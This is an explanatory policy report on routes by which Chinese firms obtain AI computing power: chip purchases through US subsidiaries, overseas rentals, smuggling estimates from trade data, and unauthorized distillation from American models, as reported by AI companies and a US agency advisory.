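The headquarters test applied only to chips going outside the United States, so a Chinese company's American subsidiary could buy chips inside the country like any other American customer. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two such buyers, RiCloud AI and Aivres. Some of the chips were then leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes that the US government has not accused either company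 of wrongdoing.

RiCloud AI is a data center company in San Jose whose parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later gained a status that gives it priority access to the best chips. Faisal (2026) summarizes these findings in *CBS Investigation* and adds that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military college. The degree may be a reason for closer checks, but it is weak evidence of what happened to the chips.

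RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. That is $400,000 a server, or $50,000 a chip if each server holds eight. Megaspeed paid an average of about $34,000 a chip for an older mix. If RiCloud's lease runs for only a few years, it would be much like a sale, because the payments could cover most or all of the hardware's cost.

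In this deal, though, the Chinese-owned company is renting the servers out, which gives a Chinese AI developer computing power only if Agencia rents them on to one. A whisky importer with 2,400 advanced chips should have to explain who will use them, but its unusual history isn't evidence that the users are Chinese.

The evidence about Aivres is stronger because reporters have traced its servers further. Its parent, Inspur, has been on the Entity List since 2023 for supporting the Chinese military, but Aivres is not listed. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely as a California company. From April 2024 to February 2026, the company's technology exports to Southeast Asia came to at least $5.6 billion, and computers with Blackwell chips made up over $3 billion of that. Asia Times, citing a later New York Times investigation, reports that the servers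 were ultimately used by Chinese customers including Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Aivres sold Megaspeed most of its chips in 2024 and 2025 and also made the servers in the INF Tech case. Under the headquarters test, the seller could have a Chinese parent and the final user could be a Chinese company, as long as the operator between them was not Chinese. Adding Aivres to the Entity List would remove one seller, but an operator could order similar servers from another manufacturer.

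### The case against tolerating rentals

Critics argue that a rented chip trains a model as well as one the developer owns. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said that the November 2026 rule closed "loopholes China has been exploiting for years". BIS gave a similar reason, saying that companies should not be able to use remote computing to get around limits on shipments.

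The critics are right on the technical point. A chip performs the same calculations whoever owns it, and a firm's distance from the data center hardly matters in training because the chips exchange most of their data with one another inside the building. Renting has disadvantages, such as the operator's profit margin and the risk of losing access in the middle of a project, but these don't make the resulting model worse.

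The argument is strongest if the controls are meant to keep the United States ahead in AI, because a rented cluster adds to Chinese developers' total computing power just as a smuggled one does. The argument is weaker for direct military use, since an army would probably not want to put secret data on a foreign company's servers. But the military could still benefit indirectly. A commercial developer could train a model in Malaysia and download it, and a military laboratory could then run it on a few dozen chips in China.

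### The case for monitored rentals

The case for tolerating rentals is that the United States has more influence over a rented chip abroad than over a smuggled one in China. American officials can't inspect or turn off a chip once it has been smuggled into China, but a chip rented out from Malaysia stays in a country that cooperates with the United States, and its operator needs American suppliers. In principle, the operator could check its customers, watch for suspicious use and end the service if the US government objected.

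How much an operator can see depends on the contract. If it manages the software, it can see which programs run. Large customers often rent whole machines and install their own software, so the operator mainly sees electricity use and network traffic. It could tell that thousands of chips had run at full load for six weeks, which suggests training, but not whether the model was for shopping or weapons design. The operator knows who pays the bill, so checking who the customers are is more realistic than checking what they compute.

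The operator also needs a reason to report what it sees. Megaspeed depended on Chinese customers, and the largest had lent it money. Before November 2026, BIS could not require monitoring as a license condition when a sale didn't need a license. Its January 2026 policy for selling H200s to China, where sales do need a license, requires the buyer to screen customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The option of monitoring rentals therefore supports licensing them on strict conditions, but offers little support for the earlier system, which required no monitoring.

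The chips could also be switched off, but the operator would have to do it. Washington can threaten to withhold future chips from the operator, which is also how the November rule puts pressure on existing data centers that don't get a license. An operator like Megaspeed would have to weigh that threat against losing its main customer, Alibaba. Without that revenue, it might not earn enough to repay its loan from Alibaba, and could then lose the business it had put up as collateral.

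The customer also keeps every model it downloaded before a late cutoff. In the roughly two years between the start of the Megaspeed investigation and the company's listing, a developer could have completed several training runs. Losing access would do much more harm to a company that needed the chips every day to serve its users than to one that had just finished training.

Rentals also earn money for American companies, though less than the rent might suggest, because Nvidia is paid for the chips and the operator collects the rent. In Megaspeed's case, Chinese-owned Aivres also kept any margin it made on the servers. Megaspeed's purchases of about $2 billion over a year were less than 2% of Nvidia's annual data center sales of roughly $115 billion. Nvidia might have sold those chips to someone else anyway, since companies around the world were competing for them. Rentals through American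 cloud companies would keep more of the money in the United States.

The remaining argument is that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia chips will buy fewer from Huawei, leaving it less money to improve its own. This can happen if Huawei has more chips than it can sell. But if Huawei is limited by how many chips it can make, as the restrictions on chipmaking machines suggest, it will sell them all and the rented chips will add to China's supply. Rentals could still keep Chinese programmers used to Nvidia's software, which would make a later switch to Huawei harder. That benefit is plausible but would take time to appear, while the extra computing power is available immediately.

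Ending legal rentals could also push some customers toward smugglers, who could then charge more. But a large rental business gives smugglers a believable reason to order thousands of servers. When a BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data center in September 2024, some of the Nvidia equipment was still in boxes. That worried officials because some companies show equipment to inspectors and later ship it elsewhere.

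## How much computing power reaches Chinese firms by these routes

Smuggled and rented chips probably make up about half of the computing power available to Chinese firms, but the share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds because no government has published a count. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was still working out which overseas chips Chinese companies rent. Outside researchers have relied on criminal cases, interviews with sellers, customs statistics and lists of foreign data centers.

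### Estimates from cases and sellers

The lowest figures count only the chips that public records mention. Kondi's 50 shipments and 56 university purchases add up to a minimum of roughly 450 chips, if the shipments cost as much per chip as Megaspeed's imports.

Researchers have to estimate the total from assumptions about unrecorded smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the estimated number of chips each one sold. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, but the model's range was 1% to 40%. A month later, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of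 the West on compute* put the 2024 figure lower, at "tens of thousands" of chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has since greatly raised its estimate. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with 90% confidence that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate combines a model of how chips leave the legal supply chain with a model of the market for them inside China.

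The supply-chain model starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 80% of the alleged total is accurate and represents a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median for this model is lower, at 530,000, partly because it discounted the biggest cases individually. The detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, which alone can change the estimate by a factor of eight.

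Epoch AI's market model relies on reporting by journalists who contacted sellers in China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, which helps explain why sellers talk to journalists. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, though the number of chips per seller is largely a guess. It also added an allowance for buyers who don't use the open market. The model's median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

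The two medians are fairly close, but the models aren't independent. They share some cases, and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. A third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and his own simulation for 2025, which gave a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

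Two disputed cases also account for almost 90% of the alleged total. Epoch AI counted about 141,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro and 111,000 for Megaspeed's missing chips. If Nvidia did later find "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, the alleged total falls to about 171,000. The December 2026 indictment could raise the estimate, since Epoch AI had assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers reached China. A single case can change these models' estimates considerably, as when news of the Super Micro charges raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

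Some of the apparent disagreement between estimates comes from differences in units. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI counts 466,000 chips, and its figure in H100-equivalents is about 40% higher because many of the chips are Blackwells, which are more powerful than H100s.

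### The gap in Malaysian trade records

Economists can use customs statistics to check for smuggling even when no smuggler has been caught. Every shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. Economists compare the two sets of records to find goods that appear in only one, a method called mirror-trade comparison.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' records of their server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

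Smuggling could produce this pattern because the two customs services enforce different laws. A smuggler in Malaysia has a reason to hide the servers from local officials, but the buyer in China breaks no Chinese export control and can declare them correctly. In October 2026, Malaysian officers seized $12.2 million worth of servers falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another. If such a shipment had reached China, Malaysia would have recorded an export of components and China an import of servers. It would take about 260 shipments of that size to account for the gap.

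Lawful trade can also leave a gap, mainly because countries record different things. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which compares Chinese and Taiwanese data, explains that China lists imports by the country that made the goods, while exporters list the place they are shipping to. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells an ordinary server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia, so the figures differ even though nobody has smuggled anything.

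Malaysia makes enough servers for this to matter. According to TrendForce (2025), Super Micro's plant in Johor, the state next to Singapore, began shipping at the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. The Taiwanese company Wiwynn also assembles servers there. If an ordinary rack sold for $200,000, a little over three months of Super Micro's full output would be worth $3.2 billion.

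Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* warns that customs codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Even confirmed AI servers might have been shipped legally. Nvidia sold China almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Less than a fifth of those would account for the gap if they had come through Malaysian factories and a third country.

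The method can also miss smuggled chips. If a smuggler moves a Taiwanese server through Malaysia and the papers in China show its true origin, China will count it as an import from Taiwan. Servers assembled in the United States, like many in the Super Micro case, would likewise count as American imports. The $3.2 billion figure could therefore be higher or lower than the true value of smuggling through Malaysia.

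Prices give a better indication of what the shipments contain. Nanos and colleagues calculated that China's server imports from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. Ordinary servers cost far less, while RiCloud's eight-chip Blackwell servers leased for $400,000 each. This is strong evidence that many of the imported machines were AI servers. However, the average price did not jump until 2026, so it is weak evidence about Juniewicz's gap in the two years before.

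Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion worth of suspicious trade for 2026, though part of it may be legal. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States began allowing licensed sales. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, those would be worth $2 billion. Some of the remaining $9 billion or so may be ordinary servers.

Nanos and colleagues give a much higher total than the other researchers, reporting that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If an eight-chip H200 server draws 10 kilowatts, that would power 150,000 servers, or 1.2 million chips. Blackwells would provide more computing power for the same electricity. The figure includes most of an additional year but still falls within Epoch AI's range for 2025. Outsiders cannot check it fully because it relies partly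 on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

### Turning dollars into chips

Two reported cases, Megaspeed's known imports and the shipments that Alice Huang allegedly helped arrange, give a price that can be used to estimate how many chips the Malaysian gap represents.

Megaspeed's imports: $4.6 billion ÷ 136,000 chips = about $33,800 a chip

Alice Huang's alleged shipments: $7.5 billion ÷ 240,000 chips = about $31,300 a chip

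At those prices, $3.2 billion buys between 95,000 and 102,000 chips. If smuggling explained the whole gap, Malaysia would account for about a fifth of the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in the same two years. That share is plausible for one country, but it doesn't confirm either figure.

Dividing the money by the price per chip gives only a rough count, because the prices include servers and average several generations of hardware. Newer chips cost more, so the same money buys fewer of them but more computing power. At the $50,000 a chip in RiCloud's lease, $3.2 billion would buy only 64,000 chips. If each equaled 2.5 H100s, together they would provide as much computing power as 160,000 H100s, 60% more than 100,000 H100s would provide.

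The two cases may overlap, so their similar prices may not be independent evidence. The Malaysian gap also should not be added to Epoch AI's total, because the missing exports may include chips from cases that Epoch AI has already counted.

| Source | Method | Period | Estimate of smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kondi | Chips named in public records | 2023 to January 2026 | About 450 chips |
| CNAS | Model based on known cases | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
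| Juniewicz | Malaysian trade gap | 2024 and 2025 | 95,000 to 102,000 chips, if smuggling explains all of it |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure plus a simulation for 2025 | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Alleged cases and seller numbers | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Nanos and colleagues | Trade and supply chain data | Through late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts, or about 1.2 million H200s |

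### Rented chips

Rentals leave no customs record in China, and the companies that know the numbers don't publish them. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power goes to firms headquartered in China, and none would say.

Zakaria therefore built his estimate from known projects. He assigned a range to each overseas data center that serves Chinese companies. The range was narrow where reporters had confirmed the number of chips, as with INF Tech. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. He then added ranges for data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. His median estimate, which he called "the mother of all uncertainties", was 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

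Another approach starts from the total supply. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, notes that American cloud providers own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. After subtracting American AI labs' share, it estimates that between 670,000 and 9 million of these could be serving China. The upper bound is hard to believe because it would leave very little for the clouds' other customers. The lower bound is more useful because it is close to the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

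The best-known projection comes from an IFP study that the South China Morning Post reported in October 2026. IFP expects remote access to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of the newspaper's article. China's total available computing power would rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million over the same period. Remote access would grow from 22% to 32% of that total and supply more than two-fifths of the increase.

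IFP made this projection before the November 2026 rule restricted remote access, so it is a better estimate of what the rule might prevent than of what will happen. IFP also used it to argue for tighter limits on cloud access and smuggling. The projected growth rate is not extreme. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so even at 2.8 million, Chinese firms would be renting a roughly constant or slightly smaller share of the world's chips.

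### The share of China's total

ChinaTalk offers the most complete breakdown of the computing power available to Chinese firms in early 2026.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents (median) | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
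| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |

Smuggled and rented chips together make up 52% of the total. Using Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling raises this to 55%. With the other two sources kept at their medians, the share is 37% if both routes are at the bottom of ChinaTalk's ranges and 70% if both are at the top. Both estimates are unlikely to be wrong by that much in the same direction, but the true share could still be far from half.

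Nick Corvino reached almost the same total as Zakaria by a different method. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, he estimated that Chinese companies need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to train and serve their models, though he described his method as less precise and more dependent on guesswork. His estimate gives the total some support but doesn't separate out how much comes from smuggling or rentals.

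Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, while ChinaTalk's figure is 16%. Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI leaves out rented chips and counts only the computing power physically in China. On that basis, ChinaTalk's figures give 25%. The remaining difference comes from Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. If the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, that is 2 million, slightly more than the 1.8 million in the country by ChinaTalk's figures.

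In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and rented chips probably make up "almost half" of China's AI compute, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure. But the split between smuggling and rentals may have changed during the year. Almost half of IFP's total for 2026 would be a little over 2 million H100-equivalents. If rentals supply 1 million of those, smuggling must supply slightly more than 1 million, which is well above ChinaTalk's median for the end of 2025 but similar to the amount implied by SemiAnalysis's power figure. This calculation combines numbers from different researchers, who may define the categories differently, but it suggests that the combined share is better established than either route's contribution.

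A model of future policy gives a similar estimate. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China, estimates that ending unregulated rentals, smuggling and H200 sales would double the American lead in computing power in 2027, from 6 times China's to 12 times. If American computing power stayed the same, Chinese firms would have lost half of theirs. Some of that loss would come from licensed H200s, so smuggling and rentals would account for somewhat less than half of Chinese firms' computing power.

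## How distillation from American models works and what evidence there is of it

Distillation lets a Chinese developer benefit from American computing power without smuggling or renting chips. The developer can pay for answers from a model that an American company has already trained, called the teacher, and use them to train its own model, called the student.

There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese developers have sent millions of requests to American models against the owners' rules. How much this improved their own models is much less certain, partly because "distillation" covers several techniques that transfer different things.

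### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. The conversion from scores to probabilities is:

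p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the teacher's score for token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature makes the small probabilities larger, so the student learns more about which unlikely tokens the teacher considers nearly right. The student's probabilities, q(i), come from the same formula, and training adjusts the student to reduce this loss:

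L = −Σ p(i) × log q(i)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The student's loss is 0.99, and a perfect copy's would be 0.90. From this one comparison, the student learns that the first word is best and that the second is a reasonable choice.

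The original method transfers a lot of information per example, but the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and the teacher and student normally need to share that vocabulary. Companies that sell access to their models over the internet don't provide these probabilities, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Chinese developers can use the method on their own models or on open-weight ones, but not on Claude or GPT.

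### What a paying customer can copy

Customers of a closed model see only the text it writes. To distill from it, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes its own model on the rest, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. For each token y in an answer, the loss is now simply:

L = −log q(y)

In the example above, the customer would see one word, not the three probabilities. If it asked the same question 1,000 times, the teacher would output the first word about 600 times, and the student's average loss would be about the same as in the original method at a temperature of 1. The customer can therefore get the same information, but has to pay for each sample. Developers usually get more for their money by asking different questions.

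Discarding bad answers can make the student better than a plain copy of the teacher. A developer can check the solution to a math problem or run a program to see if it works. If the teacher solves 60% of the problems and the developer keeps only those solutions, the student isn't trained on the wrong answers. A student can overtake its teacher, especially if its developer adds other training. Lambert points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which he believes learned much from the larger Claude Opus, was for a time the better model.

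The teacher can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A computer can score a program by testing it, but essays are harder to score automatically. For such tasks, the developer can have the teacher grade each attempt against a list of criteria. This transfers some of the teacher's judgment to the student, but the developer still has to run the student on its own chips to produce the attempts.

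None of these techniques gives the customer the teacher's parameters or any skill that the prompts don't call on. The teacher's reasoning is also hard to get. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, called the chain of thought, is valuable training data. American companies usually hide it or show only a summary. Some distillers therefore ask the model to explain how it reached an answer, but the explanation may differ from the original reasoning.

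Hiding a model's reasoning only partly protects it from distillation. In experiments with summaries from commercial models, *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that students still gained significant capability. However, according to Lambert, researchers have often seen a teacher's answers unexpectedly make the student worse, so a developer has to work out which answers to use and how to mix them with its other data.

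AI companies regularly distill their own models, because a small model is cheaper to run and can keep much of a large one's ability. OpenAI sells "mini" versions of its models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that people who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. The dispute with China is about distillation without permission. American companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

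### What the American companies have reported

Anthropic published the most detailed accusations in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a letter to two senators that June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

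| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

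Anthropic did not say how many of the 24,000 accounts each of the first three companies used, except that Moonshot used hundreds. The companies reached Claude through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted 45 days, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. A busy programmer could use Claude that much, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill.

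The evidence that these companies were behind the requests is fairly good. Anthropic said it used technical data to trace requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that such data also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and the campaign's timing fit MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

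The exact counts are less certain. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, notes that nobody outside Anthropic has verified them. At least one reseller mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so Anthropic had to decide which were which. Anthropic can also see what a company asked but not what it did with the answers, so some of the requests may have come from engineers who wanted help with their code. But the counts leave out any campaign that Anthropic missed and all use of other companies' models.

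Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to want outside confirmation. But other American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In a February 12, 2026, letter to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models.

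OpenAI told the committee that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions by hiding where their requests came from. It also said that the employees had written code to collect answers for distillation automatically, as Reuters reported in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. If that is correct, the code is better evidence of intent to distill than a large number of requests, because an engineer who only wants help with a program would not need it.

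Google has described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told the House committee in April 2026 that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese firms of distillation.

Outside researchers can sometimes work out which model, called the teacher, another model was distilled from. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tested a method on seven published models and picked the right teacher out of ten candidates every time. The teacher was always DeepSeek-R1, whose full reasoning anyone can read. The method failed for all seven models when it used only the final answers, so outsiders can't use it to check the accusations about Claude and GPT, whose reasoning is hidden.

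Chinese publications offer some evidence that doesn't depend on American companies. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 on how to distill leading models, including some on how to avoid detection. Many of the researchers who wrote about avoiding detection work for the Chinese military, the defense industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their papers show that interest in unauthorized distillation extends beyond a few startups, but they don't show what DeepSeek or Moonshot did.

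### The joint advisory of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made the accusations official. The three US agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government had ordered it.

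The agencies also called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic and OpenAI claimed much less. The scale shows that the companies badly wanted the data, but to show that distillation was the core of their work, the agencies would need to compare it with the companies' other sources of data and their own research and training runs. The agencies may have secret intelligence on this, but they published no such comparison.

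In the section on DeepSeek, the agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train its V3 and R1 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025". But at least eight of the 12 came out after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The table compares the listed models with DeepSeek's later versions, except for "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which don't match the name of any OpenAI product.

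| Model on the agencies' list | Release date | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
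| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

Later versions can explain the list only if "V3" includes V3.2, which DeepSeek released almost a year after the original. Even then, the agencies' dates are wrong, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist in mid-2025. The list is harder to explain for R1, because four of the models on it came out after R1's last update in May 2025. Perhaps the agencies took a list of every American model that DeepSeek staff used during 2025 and applied it to the company's two best-known products.

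DeepSeek may still have used distillation despite these errors, and Anthropic's evidence about DeepSeek's use of Claude doesn't depend on the list. But the list provides little evidence about the original R1, the model that shook markets in early 2025. R1 was famous for its reasoning, and the only listed models that were clearly available in time to train it, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were not reasoning models. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, isn't on the list.

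Other parts of the advisory have similar flaws. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, so the claim could be true only of a later version such as M2.1. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could use without evading any restriction. The StepFun entry is more consistent. According to Epoch AI, the newest model it lists, GPT-5.2, came out on December 11, 2025, which fits the agencies' dates of late 2025 to early 2026.

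The agencies also dispute the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself said that the figure covered only the final training run and not the research before it. But the distilled data may have cost little. Even if each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic later reported had 25,000 tokens, they would total 3.75 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the list price for text written by Claude Sonnet, that would cost about $56,000, or 1% of DeepSeek's figure. The better argument against taking $5.6 million as the price of a leading model is that creating equally good data without a teacher model could cost far more.

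### What the companies and the Chinese government reply

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba immediately responded to Reuters about the earlier accusations. Their failure to respond is not an admission, particularly for companies that might face American sanctions.

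DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers of their R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, that the model had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. The denial covers deliberate copying for the original R1, but not what the company did later with Claude or GPT.

The Chinese government has denied the accusations more firmly. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the embassy had earlier said China "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property.

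American officials accused Moonshot of using American models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and argued that distillation is common in both countries. The technique is common in both, but that doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. The ministry also promised "all necessary measures" against any action that harms Chinese interests, according to NDTV's *China accuses US of AI hegemonism amid tech theft allegations*.

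### How much capability distillation explains

Distillation can supply only a small part of the data that a large model needs. Most training happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in this stage. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together got 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, which would be 1% to 3% of V3's pretraining data. The companies therefore still had to build most of their underlying models themselves.

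The same amount is much larger relative to the data used in later stages of training. Olmo 3, an American open-weight model that Lambert helped build, used 20 billion tokens for fine-tuning. He thinks the data from Claude could "meaningfully improve" this part of a model's training. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter, but they may matter for a narrow skill. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, only about five times as many, to teach smaller models to reason.

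Those smaller models are among the best evidence of what distillation can do. DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's written answers, the same basic method that a paying customer would use. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on a set of competition math problems, against 79.8% for R1, and 62.1% on difficult science questions, against 71.5%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% and 33.8%, because a model's size limits how much it can learn from even good examples.

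Epoch AI used these results to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pretraining compute to reach the same science scores, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach the same score on one math test. Savings on single tests exaggerate the overall benefit because a developer can choose training examples that resemble the test. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that, across a wider range of skills, distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold but probably not tenfold. The student models learned from R1's full reasoning, which American companies don't show their customers, so a Chinese company distilling Claude would probably save less.

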